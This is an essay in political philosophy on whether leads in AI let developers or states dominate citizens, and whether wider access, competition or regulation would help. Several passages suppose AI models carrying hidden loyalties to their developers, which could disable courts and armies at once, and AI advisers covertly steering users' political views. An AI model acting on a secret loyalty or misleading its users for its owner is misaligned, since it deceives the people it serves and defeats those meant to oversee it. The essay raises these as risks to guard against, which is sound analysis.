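Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on coups, thinks power could also become concentrated without one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes a scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the technology companies that run them. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the largest handouts wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and most people don't object because they are getting richer.

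Better AI gives those who have it power over other people by removing what those people can bargain with. People own their labour, nobody can easily take it from them, and they can withhold it by striking. Once AI can do everything of economic value, a strike threatens no one. Citizens might then live very comfortably on state payments, but their position would be like that of a kind master's slaves, who live well only while he remains kind.

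Hadshar compares such a country with states that rely on oil revenue. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a healthy democracy. One explanation is that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that other established democracies may also cope with AI. Another is that 30 percent is too small a share to undermine democracy. AI could eventually provide nearly all of a state's revenue, so if this second explanation is right, even established democracies may not cope. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is correct.

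Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objects that pensioners and the unemployed keep their votes although they produce little. Hadshar replies that most of the world doesn't live in a democracy, that beliefs about who deserves a vote could change quickly once AI writes much of what people read, and that she would rather not rely on the goodwill of the powerful. The security of pensioners is also weak evidence of how people would fare in a country that needs nobody's work, because pensioners vote in countries that still need workers, and those workers expect to become pensioners themselves.

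This route is mostly a prediction about future AI. Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving, she wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration of power, only about the moderate kind familiar from history.

Another form of dependence exists already. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that AI systems in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration have arbitrary power over citizens' basic liberties. If such a system denies someone treatment, that person may be unable to work and may have no way to contest the decision. Explaining the decision would not be enough, because a dictator who explains his decisions still has arbitrary power. Maas wants laws that give citizens a say in how organisations build and use these systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that people might eventually need AI controlled by a handful of corporations to take part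 in society.

But an institution can dominate people in this way without having better AI than anyone else. A hospital that scores patients with a mediocre system and gives them no way to appeal dominates them as much as it would with the best model. The complaint is against the institution that uses the system, so giving patients a better chatbot might not help them.

### Influence over what people believe

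Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, but not persuading them with good reasons. An AI that argues well therefore gives its owner no objectionable power unless the owner can use it to mislead. Misleading a whole public would require many people to rely on the same few systems, and the misleading claims would have to change what those people do.

80,000 Hours imagines two AI companies that want to merge. No one forbids citizens to oppose the merger, but when they ask their personal AI advisers about it, the advisers argue persuasively that it serves the national interest. These advisers are usually less advanced versions of the same two companies' models.

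Some evidence suggests that owners are willing to try this. In the AXRP interview, Davidson accuses Elon Musk of altering the instructions given to Grok, his company's chatbot, to make it promote political views he likes. This is better evidence of motive than of power, because people noticed, and users who distrust one chatbot can consult another. Those safeguards would fail if all the main systems leaned the same way, or if the slant became too subtle to detect.

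Hadshar gives this route more weight than Davidson does. She worries that people will no longer understand what is happening well enough to unite against a few people trying to rule the world, even though almost nobody wants that outcome. If she is right, influence over belief matters mainly because it disables the checks on the other kinds of power.

### Surveillance and security

Surveillance gives the watcher power over people when the watcher can act on what it learns. An official who can read a journalist's messages can frighten the journalist's sources without arresting anyone. States once needed many informers and analysts to monitor people on a large scale, and AI can take over much of that work. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, democratic governments too have significantly increased their investment in AI surveillance. Whether their surveillance amounts to domination depends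 on how well courts and legislatures supervise it.

Computer security is the clearest case so far of a lead in AI giving a developer power over outsiders. Anthropic let chosen partners use Claude Mythos Preview, its model for finding software vulnerabilities, before the public could. Someone who finds a flaw can repair it or exploit it. While only one company and its partners have such a model, the safety of other people's systems depends partly on which they choose. Anthropic and its partners chose to repair flaws, but republicans would ask what would have happened if they had chosen otherwise. Part of the answer is that breaking into computers is a crime, which police could investigate and courts could punish.

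### Law and rivalry in the Anthropic dispute

A dispute in 2026 tested some of these checks. Anthropic's contract terms barred the American military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax them. In February, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

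In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, but in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a different law. The majority held that balancing the competing risks was up to the President and the Secretary of War (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, warning that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

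This should somewhat reassure anyone who fears that AI companies already rule over governments. One of the world's leading developers could not impose its terms on the state, partly because the state had another supplier. But competition between developers also made the company a weaker check on the state. A government may have no one else to turn to when soldiers refuse an order, but it may be able to replace an unwilling developer with a competitor within a day. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a "warning shot".

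The dispute was also an easy case for the law in one respect, because both sides stated openly what they wanted, whereas a court cannot rule on a secret loyalty that nobody has found.

### When does a lead become domination?

A developer with better AI dominates other people when it knows that it could override their basic liberties, and would probably succeed against whatever resistance they and their institutions could put up in time. If it wins every contract because its AI is better, it has an advantage over its rivals, but that alone doesn't mean it dominates them.

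Leads in AI are temporary, so whether one gives its holder power over other people depends partly on how quickly it can be used. Anthropic's best internal model is roughly three to six months ahead of its released ones. Suppose rivals could catch up in six months, but using the better model to take control of a country would take a year. The rivals would then have comparable AI before the attempt was complete, and could help stop it if they noticed. If the attempt took only a week, a one-month lead might be enough. No particular gap on a capability index can therefore mark the point at which a lead becomes a threat, and the same gap might threaten a small country with weak courts but not a large one with strong courts.

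It also matters whether the checks are independent. If a country's courts, auditors and army all rely on AI from the company they are supposed to restrain, a single hidden loyalty in that AI could disable them all together. Davidson thinks that having even two developers who train their models separately would reduce this risk considerably. Each could audit the other's models, and an army could use one developer's system to control a robot and give the other's the power to shut it down.

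By this standard, the public evidence does not establish that any developer dominated a whole population in 2026. The police, the courts, rivals and a developer's own staff could still stop it. Domination is more arguable for people whose computers are badly defended, and hardest to judge for internal models that outsiders can't examine. Governments need less of a lead in AI than companies do, because they already command the police and the army. They mainly need AI that removes their dependence on human cooperation.

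### Can a market dominate people?

So far this section has treated the dominating party as a single person, company or government. But several developers together might leave people with no choice, even if none of them could do so alone. Pettit holds that a dominating party must be an agent, so on his view a market can't dominate anyone. Jaarte disagrees in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*.

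In Jaarte's example, Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, upstream of Bart, a fisherman. Waste from either plant alone is harmless, but waste from both would poison the fish. Without consulting the other, each owner tells Bart that they will hold back their waste only if he pays $1,000 a month. Bart has to pay one of them, though neither could have forced him alone. Jaarte argues that Bart would be no better or worse off if the two had planned it together, so if the planned version would be domination, the unplanned one is too. On this account, a group dominates someone if its members share a tendency to behave in a way that amounts to uncontrolled interference in that person's basic liberties.

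Jaarte applies this to investors who would each move their money abroad if a government raised taxes, which leads the government to give up its plans. AI developers could be in the same position. Suppose five of them supply a country's hospitals, banks and offices, and each would withdraw if the country passed a strict law. The country could manage without any one of them but not without all five, so its parliament drops the law without the developers needing to meet.

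One objection is that everyone in a modern economy depends on many strangers. Jaarte answers that mutual dependence isn't domination, and that the investors have far more power over ordinary citizens than citizens have over them. A harder objection is that competition may leave the investors no choice. If a firm that stays and pays the tax would lose its customers to foreign rivals, the country will suffer a recession whatever the investors decide. Jaarte replies that a murderer is still a murderer even if someone else would have killed the victim a second later, and that a recession caused by investors is humiliating for citizens because it shows them who is in charge.

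This reply is in tension with the river example, where the point was that Bart had the same options with or without a plan. If citizens have the same options whoever causes the recession, it isn't obvious why the cause should matter so much. Jaarte can say that Bart is at the mercy of powerful people in both versions, while a recession may come from millions of ordinary choices. That is a real difference, but it makes the wrong depend heavily on what the situation expresses.

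Whether or not this counts as domination, it can't simply replace domination by a single agent in the argument about AI. Jaarte's definition covers only groups whose members are disposed to act in the harmful way, because otherwise any imaginable group would dominate everyone. Five developers who would never withdraw therefore dominate nobody, even if they could bring the country to a halt. A complaint against them needs evidence of how they would behave, whereas a complaint against a single all-powerful company does not.

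The remedy also differs, because splitting the five developers into ten would change nothing if all ten would still leave. Jaarte suggests making it harder or less rewarding to leave, through capital controls or common economic policies across countries.

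## Would wider access reduce domination or spread it?

Someone who agrees that a few AI developers dominate everyone else could want to reduce the developers' power without wanting everyone to have the same AI. Abolishing slavery, for example, took away the masters' legal right to use whips without giving every slave one. Whether wide access is the remedy depends on what it would let people do to the developers and to each other.

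### Protecting, regulating and empowering

In *Freedom as Antipower* (1996), Pettit asked how a society can get rid of domination. Putting the weak in charge of the strong would only change who dominates whom. But Pettit denies that power over others is a fixed quantity that a society can at best share out evenly. If two people can each interfere with the other, each can punish the other's interference, so neither can interfere with impunity. A court can also punish interference without being able to interfere with anyone at will.

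Pettit describes three strategies, which a society can combine. It can protect the weak, mainly through criminal law and basic laws that no majority can change at will. It can regulate the strong, for example by limiting government through elections, term limits and rights of appeal, and business through rules against monopoly and unfair dismissal. And it can empower the weak with resources such as schooling, transport, health insurance and legal aid. He observes that educated and well-informed people are harder to push around or deceive.

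For AI, protection would include securing hospital computers and prosecuting people who break into them, whatever software they used. Regulation would include outside testing of a developer's internal models and a right to appeal automated decisions. Only empowerment requires giving more people access to advanced AI.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit contrasts reciprocal power, which enables the weaker party to defend themselves, with constitutional provision, which relies on law and institutions to check the stronger party or remove its power. Legal aid has elements of both. It helps a tenant defend themselves against a landlord, but a lawyer is useful only if there is a court that the landlord has to obey.

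Regulating developers and widening access can each increase domination. Pettit warns that a society may give its police such strong powers that they become a greater threat than the people they restrain. A regulator able to seize any company's model might be dangerous in the same way. Pettit also argues that strengthening only some people usually leaves the rest less able to defend themselves against the new elite. If a developer extends access from its own staff to fifty chosen companies, everyone else may face fifty powerful organisations instead of one. The effect is better if those companies use the model to repair software that everyone relies on.

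### Land, militias and AI for the public

James Harrington, an English republican, made the classic case for reciprocal power in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656). He thought that political power follows the ownership of land, because whoever owns the land can feed an army. In his view, a man who owns three-quarters of a country will rule it absolutely, whatever its laws, and a republic can last only if land is spread so widely that no small group outweighs the people. He therefore proposed that no one own land yielding more than £2,000 a year. He estimated that all the country's land yielded £10 million a year, so at least 5,000 people would have to own it.

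This was far from equal ownership, since 5,000 families could still have owned everything in a country of about five million people. Harrington wanted to spread ownership widely enough that a few people could not control the country. The closest equivalent in AI would be a limit on one company's share of the world's compute, which would not give ordinary households any compute.

Harrington's citizens also served as the army. A ruler can turn hired soldiers against the public more easily than he can turn the public against itself. If automation removes this check, the public will need some other source of power.

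The best argument for reciprocal power is that laws need people to enforce them. A right to appeal does little for a patient who can't understand the decision against her. Legislators who can't evaluate what a developer tells them may pass the law the developer drafted. Someone who prefers constitutional provision still has a reason to give advanced AI to the citizens, courts and legislatures this approach relies on.

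*Building Political Superintelligence*, an online essay on AI and democracy, proposes that each citizen have an AI delegate. The delegate could follow council and school board meetings, claim benefits its user has not claimed, and track what elected representatives do between elections. Few voters have time for this, which leaves representatives free to pursue their own ends. The essay cites Snyder and Strömberg's finding that more intensive newspaper coverage in the United States led to better-informed voters and harder-working legislators. If AI delegates had a similar effect, they would restrain politicians without being able to overpower anyone.

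AI agents are not yet ready for this job. In one experiment the essay describes, an AI system's recommendations on shareholder votes largely matched those of professional advisers, but small changes in wording easily reversed them. In another, AI agents that had to govern themselves expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and achieved almost nothing. Better design may fix these problems, but the delegates' dependence on the developers' models is harder to fix. A citizen might ask her delegate to file a complaint against the company that controls it, and the delegate would be little use if the company could disable it.

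Harrington himself did not rely on reciprocal power alone. To explain why one assembly should propose laws and another vote on them, he gave the example of two girls sharing a cake. If one cuts and the other chooses, both get a fair share. The weaker girl doesn't need to become as strong as the other, but somebody may have to stop the stronger one from taking the whole cake.

### When everyone has a gun

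Andreas Schmidt's *Domination without Inequality?* (2018) explains how giving everyone equal power can still leave people dominated. MacRae (2024), in *Does domination require unequal power?*, quotes its main example, a Wild West setting in which everyone is a superb shot. Whoever shoots first will almost certainly kill, and nobody will avenge or prosecute the killing. Everyone has equal power, but each person can kill any other at will, so by the usual republican definition everyone dominates everyone else.

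Equal weapons provide a check only if the victim, or someone else, can still respond after an attack. In Schmidt's example, a victim who has been killed can't shoot back, and Schmidt stipulates that nobody will do it for him. The guns therefore don't provide the mutual check that reciprocal power is supposed to provide.

Suppose only one of a town's 100 people has a gun. That person dominates the other 99. If the town gives everyone else a gun too, each person dominates 99 others, and the number of cases of domination rises from 99 to 9,900 (100 × 99). If the town confiscates the only gun instead, nobody dominates anyone. Power is equal in both outcomes, so equality alone is not enough to make people free.

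Schmidt uses this reasoning to support gun control in real societies, where people have police and courts to protect them. That protection makes a large difference, since most people don't want to go to prison. But prison comes after the killing and doesn't deter someone willing to accept it, so gun owners retain some power that nothing effectively checks. Republican theorists thus have a reason to restrict guns that doesn't depend on how many people gun owners shoot. They would have the same reason to restrict an AI capability that let anyone ruin anyone else.

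MacRae replies that the gunslingers depend on one another's will but do not dominate one another, because none of them is another's servant or inferior. If we call this domination, he argues, we lose sight of what was wrong with the kind master, who stood above his slaves. In another reply, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bengtson argues that the gunslingers' power is unequal after all.

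MacRae is right that nobody in Schmidt's example has a master in the ordinary sense. But the people in that example fail Pettit's eyeball test, because others' power plainly gives them good reason for fear. Giving everyone equally dangerous AI would be a poor remedy under either definition of domination. It could end domination as MacRae defines it while leaving everyone terrified, and it would not end domination as Schmidt defines it.

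But Schmidt's argument doesn't justify leaving the AI with its developer. If only one person in the town has a gun, the other 99 are still at his mercy. If the town can't confiscate the gun, perhaps because it needs one for defence against outsiders, someone else must control how he uses it.

Giving people more powerful tools may also leave their place in society unchanged. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi 2025) defends Dorothea Gädeke's view that a power to interfere is domination only if it rests on a lasting, structural asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South and robs an elderly slaver. The robber briefly has power over the slaver, but the law still treats the robber as property, so he is still the dominated one, and a better weapon would not change that. Similarly,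 a patient with the best AI may gain little if the hospital has no duty to answer her.

Individual weapons are also a weak defence against groups. Simpson gives the example of a Dalit, a member of India's lowest social group, who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he can handle any single attacker, but an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to join him in an attack. The weak could combine as well, but this brings back Simpson's dilemma, that a public strong enough to resist the state could also dominate any individual.

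This dilemma is less severe if citizens' resources work better against institutions than against neighbours. A rifle works about as well against either. A vote, a newspaper or a right to sue the government can help bring down a minister but gives its holder little power over a neighbour. Advocates of wide access should therefore ask which uses of AI help people challenge institutions more than they help people dominate each other.

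### Which uses of AI are like guns?

A use of AI is like a gun if it lets one person override another's choices even if the other person has the same AI. It is like literacy if it mainly helps people understand their situation and make up their own minds, as explaining a contract or translating a letter from a court clearly does.

AI legal help is more likely to harm others, since its purpose is often to defeat someone. A tenant with a good AI lawyer may cost her landlord a lot of money. But a judge decides the case and can reject either side's arguments, so neither side can impose its will on the other. This might change if one side could use thousands of agents to file more lawsuits than a critic could answer. Courts would then need to limit how much anyone may file, to stop those with the most compute from overwhelming their opponents.

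People with access to an AI that can design pathogens can still be infected by a pathogen that someone else designs with it, just as gun owners can still be shot. Surveillance has the same problem, though it isn't lethal. If everyone could read everyone else's messages, each person would be at the mercy of every neighbour, employer and former spouse. Fear of exposure would deter blackmailers only if their own secrets were as damaging as their victims', and a gay teenager in a hostile town has much more to lose than his classmates do.

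Finding flaws in software endangers people unless the flaws can be repaired before attackers use them. If a hospital needs three months to update its equipment, and everyone gets a new model for finding flaws on the same day, attackers have three months to use it against the hospital. Giving the software's maintainers the model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, can therefore reduce domination for a while, even though fewer people have access. But the developer then decides who gets early access, and an outside body might be a better judge of who needs it.

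The same model can serve all these purposes, so anyone who downloads it for help with tenancy law also gets its ability to break into banks. A company that runs the model as a service can refuse some requests, though this gives it power over what its users do. A government could also pay for a legal advice service based on the best available model, which would let people share one of the model's benefits without giving them unrestricted use of it.

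Pettit's theory gives a reason for caution about banning the strongest models altogether, even though a ban would be simpler. He imagines a bleak society where people suffer little domination but have very few choices, either because protecting themselves is so burdensome or because the laws are needlessly restrictive. He argues that freedom also requires extending the range of choices people can make without being at someone's mercy. If a ban protected people from AI but also deprived them of medical and legal help they could safely have had, it would make their society a little more like the bleak one.

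Wide access could also weaken the institutions that protect people from each other. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) warns that AI could either give a state unprecedented means of surveillance and control or spread so fast to private groups that the state could no longer govern. If a government is too weak to stop a local gang, the people living under that gang are still dominated. Anyone arguing for wide access therefore has to explain how the police and the courts would remain effective once others had the same AI.

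### How many suppliers are enough?

Competition could reduce a developer's power without giving anyone the means to harm others. Robert Taylor argued in *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) that republicans should value competitive markets for the same reason they value the rule of law, because both protect people from arbitrary interference. An employer can't easily bully a worker who could get an equally good job elsewhere, so the worker doesn't need to retaliate or rely on the employer's kindness. Similarly, AI users are safer if they can move their records and tools to another supplier easily and cheaply.

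Two suppliers might seem to be enough, since anyone whom one of them cuts off can go to the other. This will usually work for a single critic, because a rival almost always has room for another customer. It might not work if a supplier cut off a whole country. Suppose there are *n* suppliers of equal size, and each normally uses a fraction *u* of its compute to serve that country. If one withdraws, the others can take over its customers only if their capacity is at least equal to total demand:

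*n* − 1 ≥ *nu*, so *n* ≥ 1/(1 − *u*)

Two suppliers are enough to cover the withdrawal of one if they use half their capacity, five if they use 80 percent, and ten if they use 90 percent. If two suppliers might withdraw together, these numbers double.

The calculation assumes that the suppliers' models are equally good and that nothing can stop them all at once. If one supplier's model is much better than the rest, a user who leaves that supplier may lose business to competitors who stay. If all ten suppliers rely on the same chipmaker or data centre operator, that company could cut off every user, and the country would in effect have a single supplier.

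Suppliers may also act alike without a formal agreement. A few companies that study one another's prices and terms of use every day could easily become what Lovett calls a "latent team", ready to act together at short notice. Suppose one of them stops serving journalists who investigate the AI industry, and each of the others finds it convenient to do the same. No supplier will then serve the journalists, even if there are ten suppliers and their executives have never discussed it. Competition law is better at dealing with secret agreements than with companies that copy each other, so a rule against refusing customers for such reasons might protect the journalists better than an eleventh supplier would.

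Labour republicans in nineteenth-century America raised a deeper objection to relying on exit. The *Journal of United Labor*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complained that because a few people owned the land and tools, "the worker cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master". Workers could leave any particular boss but still needed one. Similarly, if people come to need advanced AI for their jobs, they may be able to leave any particular developer but not all of them. Taylor could reply that with enough competition, no boss or developer can exploit this need. That seems right about prices and quality of service, but it is less convincing about terms that no competitor wants to offer, such as giving users a say in what the models will refuse to do.

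Being able to switch to another developer does not help people who fear what a company could do to them with a model it keeps to itself, because they were never its customers. Rival developers might still protect them by detecting or resisting an attack. Governments can also switch developers, as the American military did when it moved from Anthropic to OpenAI.

### Who needs access most?

For Pettit, people need legal protection, a way to seek redress and, arguably, resources if they lack them, to be secure in their basic liberties. By this standard, access to AI matters only to the extent that it makes people more secure. They should have wide access to AI that helps them understand and challenge decisions that affect them. Where AI can be used against others, as a gun can, people need effective checks on everyone who has it, including its developer.

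Some of those checks let outsiders examine a model without giving them access for their own purposes. For example, an auditor might test a company's internal model for hidden loyalties but not be able to use it to run her own business. If she can stop the company from using a dangerous model, she may do more to reduce domination than giving many more people subscriptions would.

Among individuals, the strongest claims belong to people whose lives depend on decisions they can't easily challenge, such as patients, tenants and people on state benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses where algorithms assign work, cut the hours of workers who miss their targets and sometimes fire them, and where workers usually can't contest the decision. *Republicanism at Work* applies Pettit's theory to the workplace and says the state should help provide the resources people need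 to resist domination. In a warehouse, giving a strong AI system to the union might be better than giving a weak one to each worker. The union could examine a year of everyone's shifts for signs of unfair treatment and call a strike if it found any.

Courts, legislatures and regulators also need access, and they might get too little if a government divided its AI budget equally among citizens. But it would be dangerous to give advanced AI to the state as if it were a single body. If ministers have it while judges and opposition parties do not, the government becomes stronger relative to the institutions that restrain it. A republican would want public defenders to have AI at least as good as the prosecutors', for the same reason.

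The people most in need of protection are often the least able to direct an AI system. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Faculty Book* quotes Pettit's warning that a society without social insurance leaves people "to be blown about by others." Legal aid gives such people a lawyer rather than law books. Similarly, a woman fighting an eviction may be better off with an adviser who uses the best AI for her than with a free subscription to it.

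## Is unequal access unjust even where no one is dominated?

Suppose no one in a country is dominated. Its courts and inspectors can stop any AI developer from interfering in people's lives, and nobody has reason to fear or flatter the people who control the strongest models. But one citizen in ten has much better AI than everyone else. Do the others have a complaint?

Unequal access may be unjust even where no one is dominated, as an old case from medicine suggests. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mother and child in a difficult birth. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how the family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, hiding it under surgical drapes to protect their business. A Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, published a similar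 device in 1723, and other doctors adopted it within a decade. Most people will think that something went badly wrong, even though by Pettit's definition the Chamberlens dominated none of the women who died in the meantime. Keeping a new remedy secret didn't take away any option those women already had.

The wrong may not have been inequality. The women lacked something they needed to survive, and that would have been just as bad for them if the Chamberlens' own patients had fared no better. Theories of justice differ on whether the injustice lies in having too little or in having less than others, so they also differ on how much access each person should have.

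### Is AI a primary good?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their place in society. These people would need a measure of advantage that works whatever they turn out to want from life. Rawls measured advantage by people's shares of primary goods, which he defined as "all-purpose means" for pursuing one's aims (quoted in *Artificial Persons*, 2026). Primary goods include rights, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect, which are the features of a society that help its members feel that their lives and plans are worthwhile.

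Sharp and colleagues suggest that AI agents could count as a primary good, because an agent that can plan, search and negotiate is useful both to someone opening a shop and to someone organising a pilgrimage. The resulting policy, which they call "universal basic agency", would entitle every citizen to agents good enough to make a real difference, even if others had better ones or more of them.

The case for treating AI as a separate primary good is strongest for systems that money can't buy. Being useful for almost any purpose isn't enough to make something a primary good in its own right. Electricity is that useful, but Rawls didn't need to list it because people with a fair share of income can buy it. They can also buy an AI subscription, but not a model that its developer won't sell. Neither a millionaire nor a cleaner has access to Anthropic's best internal model, so comparing their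 incomes doesn't measure the advantage that Anthropic's staff have over both.

Universal basic agency also requires less than Rawls would. Under his difference principle, inequalities in income and wealth are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off, even when everyone has a decent minimum. If AI were a primary good like income and wealth, people with superior agents would have to show that the worst-off do better under this arrangement than under any alternative. Sharp and colleagues might prefer to compare AI with the basic liberties, for which Rawls required an adequate scheme, though he also required that the scheme be the same for everyone.

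Rawls applied his principles of justice to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its major institutions, such as the constitution, property law and the organisation of the economy. Outside that structure, he left people relatively free to pursue their own goals. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that AI has become part of the basic structure because it is now used to help decide who gets bail, a mortgage or public housing. These decisions deeply affect people's prospects, and their effects accumulate, so without regulation some people could end up too poor to refuse whatever the rich offer them.

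Gabriel concludes from this that institutions that use AI must meet strict demands. For instance, they must be able to justify their systems publicly, and a company's private goals are not enough. But these demands apply to AI that institutions use on people, and have little bearing on who should be able to use AI for themselves. A tenant could get a fair decision from a housing office's system without ever having used a chatbot, and a company's internal research model doesn't decide who gets housing. A Rawlsian who objected to the company's position would have to object to the laws of property and competition that permit it, and take that complaint to the legislature.

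### Careers and politics

Rawls did not want people's prospects to depend on the family they were born into. His principle of fair equality of opportunity requires that people with similar ability and ambition have roughly equal chances of reaching desirable positions. Gabriel stresses that this takes more than making the final decision without discrimination.

Two equally able sixteen-year-olds want to study medicine. One's parents pay for an excellent AI tutor, while the other shares a free chatbot with two brothers. If the tutor affects who gets into medical school, the second student has a complaint, even if nobody has power over him and his education is good enough for a comfortable life. He needs AI roughly as good as his competitors have. This standard is demanding, but it applies only to uses of AI that affect competition for education and jobs, so it gives a retired couple no claim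 to better AI for planning a holiday.

Rich families already hire human tutors. If every school offered a competent AI tutor, the difference between that tutor and a premium one might matter less than the present difference between having a private tutor and having none. Someone who cares about equal opportunity should look at the whole gap between rich and poor students' chances, which could shrink even while the gap between their AI systems grew.

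Rawls set an even stricter standard for politics. He thought citizens should have the same political rights and also roughly the same chance of influencing policy, whatever their wealth. He called this second requirement the fair value of the political liberties. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) describes access to frontier models as becoming "a gating factor on effective political participation", and recommends treating models and compute as public infrastructure. The paper offers little evidence that this has happened yet, but it plausibly could. Sharp and colleagues point out that well-funded groups could use large numbers of agents to overwhelm a public consultation. Suppose a council invites comments on a new road, and the construction company's agents submit 9,000 well-argued letters to the residents' 60. The residents would still have the right to comment, but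 much less chance of influencing the decision.

One solution is to give the residents the same agents. Another is for the council to accept only one letter from each person, much as some countries cap campaign spending instead of giving every candidate as much money as the richest has. Such a cap works less well against a lobbyist whose AI helps him find better arguments, because the council can hardly limit the quality of people's arguments. For political uses of that kind, Rawls's theory comes close to requiring equal access for every citizen.

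### A guaranteed minimum

Many philosophers think Rawls asked for too much. Sufficientarians hold that justice requires everyone to have enough, and that it doesn't matter in itself if some have more. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, proposes a policy of this kind. Congress would give every American a monthly allowance of tokens, the short snippets of text in which AI companies measure use. People could spend them on any certified model, and Congress would pay for the allowance with a levy on the largest developers or with money that now subsidises telephone and broadband services.

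Frazier contrasts this with two ideas from the industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested giving each citizen a monthly share of one of the company's future models, which Frazier thinks would leave one company with too much control. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has proposed distributing access by auction, but an auction wouldn't guarantee anyone access.

Frazier gives the example of Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer used AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer used it to deny a claim, and her largest competitor used it to cut costs and undercut her prices. Maria has a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. A sufficientarian can readily support giving her enough help to understand the insurer's denial and appeal it. But no fixed allowance would let her keep up with a competitor who can always buy more, and a sufficientarian has to say that losing customers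 to a better-run restaurant is no injustice if Maria still has enough to live on. Frazier uses both problems to argue for the same minimum, but that minimum addresses only the problem with the insurer.

Tokens are also an odd unit for a minimum, since a million tokens from a weak model may not produce one good letter of appeal. It would be better to define the minimum by what people need to get done. Ordinary models may be good enough for legal questions. Frazier reports a study by Julian Nyarko of Stanford in which law professors preferred AI-generated answers to those of fellow professors 75 percent of the time.

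Human rights offer one way to decide what counts as enough. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people have a claim to a technology if it is necessary for securing rights such as health and education, or is the best feasible way to secure them. They accept that AI doesn't yet pass the stricter test of necessity for most ordinary uses. But they also think the standard can rise, because what people can reasonably expect from a decent life depends on the technology of their time.

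The minimum can also rise because of what other people have. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a linen shirt had become a necessity in Britain, where even a day labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without one, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. If employers and public offices assume that everyone has an AI agent, a person without one will be in the position of Smith's labourer without a shirt. Sufficientarians would then have reason to care about what AI other people have, since the minimum would depend on it.

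### What people can do with the same access

Two people with identical AI subscriptions may benefit from them unequally. One might be an English-speaking accountant in Sydney and the other a Tamil-speaking farmer whose village has electricity for six hours a day. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach partly to deal with such differences. It judges a society by what people are actually able to do and be.

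In Nussbaum's version, a life of dignity requires a threshold level of each of ten capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) argues that the AI industry makes these thresholds harder to reach in low- and middle-income countries.

Part of their case is that people in these countries miss out on benefits. The world has over 7,000 languages, but more than half of online content is in English. In a 2023 study, ChatGPT translated less well and invented more facts in languages with little online text, such as Javanese, than in French and Chinese. In another, several models tended to produce ungrammatical or meaningless sentences in Indonesian, Malay and Tamil. Models have improved enormously since then, so these studies are better evidence of which speakers were behind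 than of how large the gap is now. A more basic obstacle is that two billion people have no internet connection, according to figures Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite.

The rest of the case concerns harms that wider access wouldn't cure. Mining for the minerals in AI hardware injures workers and poisons their communities. People who sort violent or abusive material for AI companies report lasting trauma. A family with contaminated water needs clean water much more than a better chatbot. Sahebi and Formosa therefore recommend labour standards and stricter mining rules, as well as investment in neglected languages and digital infrastructure. They also admit that the thresholds are hard to locate. Their evidence supports the concern that AI is pushing people in the wrong direction more clearly than it shows that unequal access has pushed anyone below a threshold.

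For those who miss out, the capability approach can require more than equal access. The farmer might need a reliable power supply, a model that works well in Tamil and someone to help him use it, while the accountant needs no such help.

Rich countries may not owe the farmer all this as a matter of justice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) notes, philosophers have tended to focus on inequalities between people in the same state, and Rawls refused to extend the difference principle to the whole world. But even the least demanding theories set a minimum for what rich countries owe, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy falls far short of it. So the dispute over how much more rich countries owe may not matter much for the farmer, though it matters more for an engineer in Poland who has plenty of AI but less than an engineer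 in California.

### Counting for less than other people

Some egalitarians care less about what people have than about whether they can deal with each other as equals. Elizabeth Anderson and Samuel Scheffler are prominent defenders of this view, known as relational equality. Niko Kolodny's theory of subordination is broadly of the same kind, and it is more useful than Pettit's for assessing a country that has abolished domination.

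On Kolodny's view, as described by Pettit, who disagrees with it, one person can be subordinate to another in several ways. The other person may have power over them, have more power than they do over how third parties behave, or enjoy more regard for no good reason. Ending domination addresses only the first of these. Suppose two neighbours want different things from their town council, and one usually gets her way because her AI agents study every councillor's record and prepare a persuasive case each week. She can't interfere with her neighbour's basic liberties, and he lacks nothing he needs. On Kolodny's theory, he can still complain that she counts for more in the town than he does.

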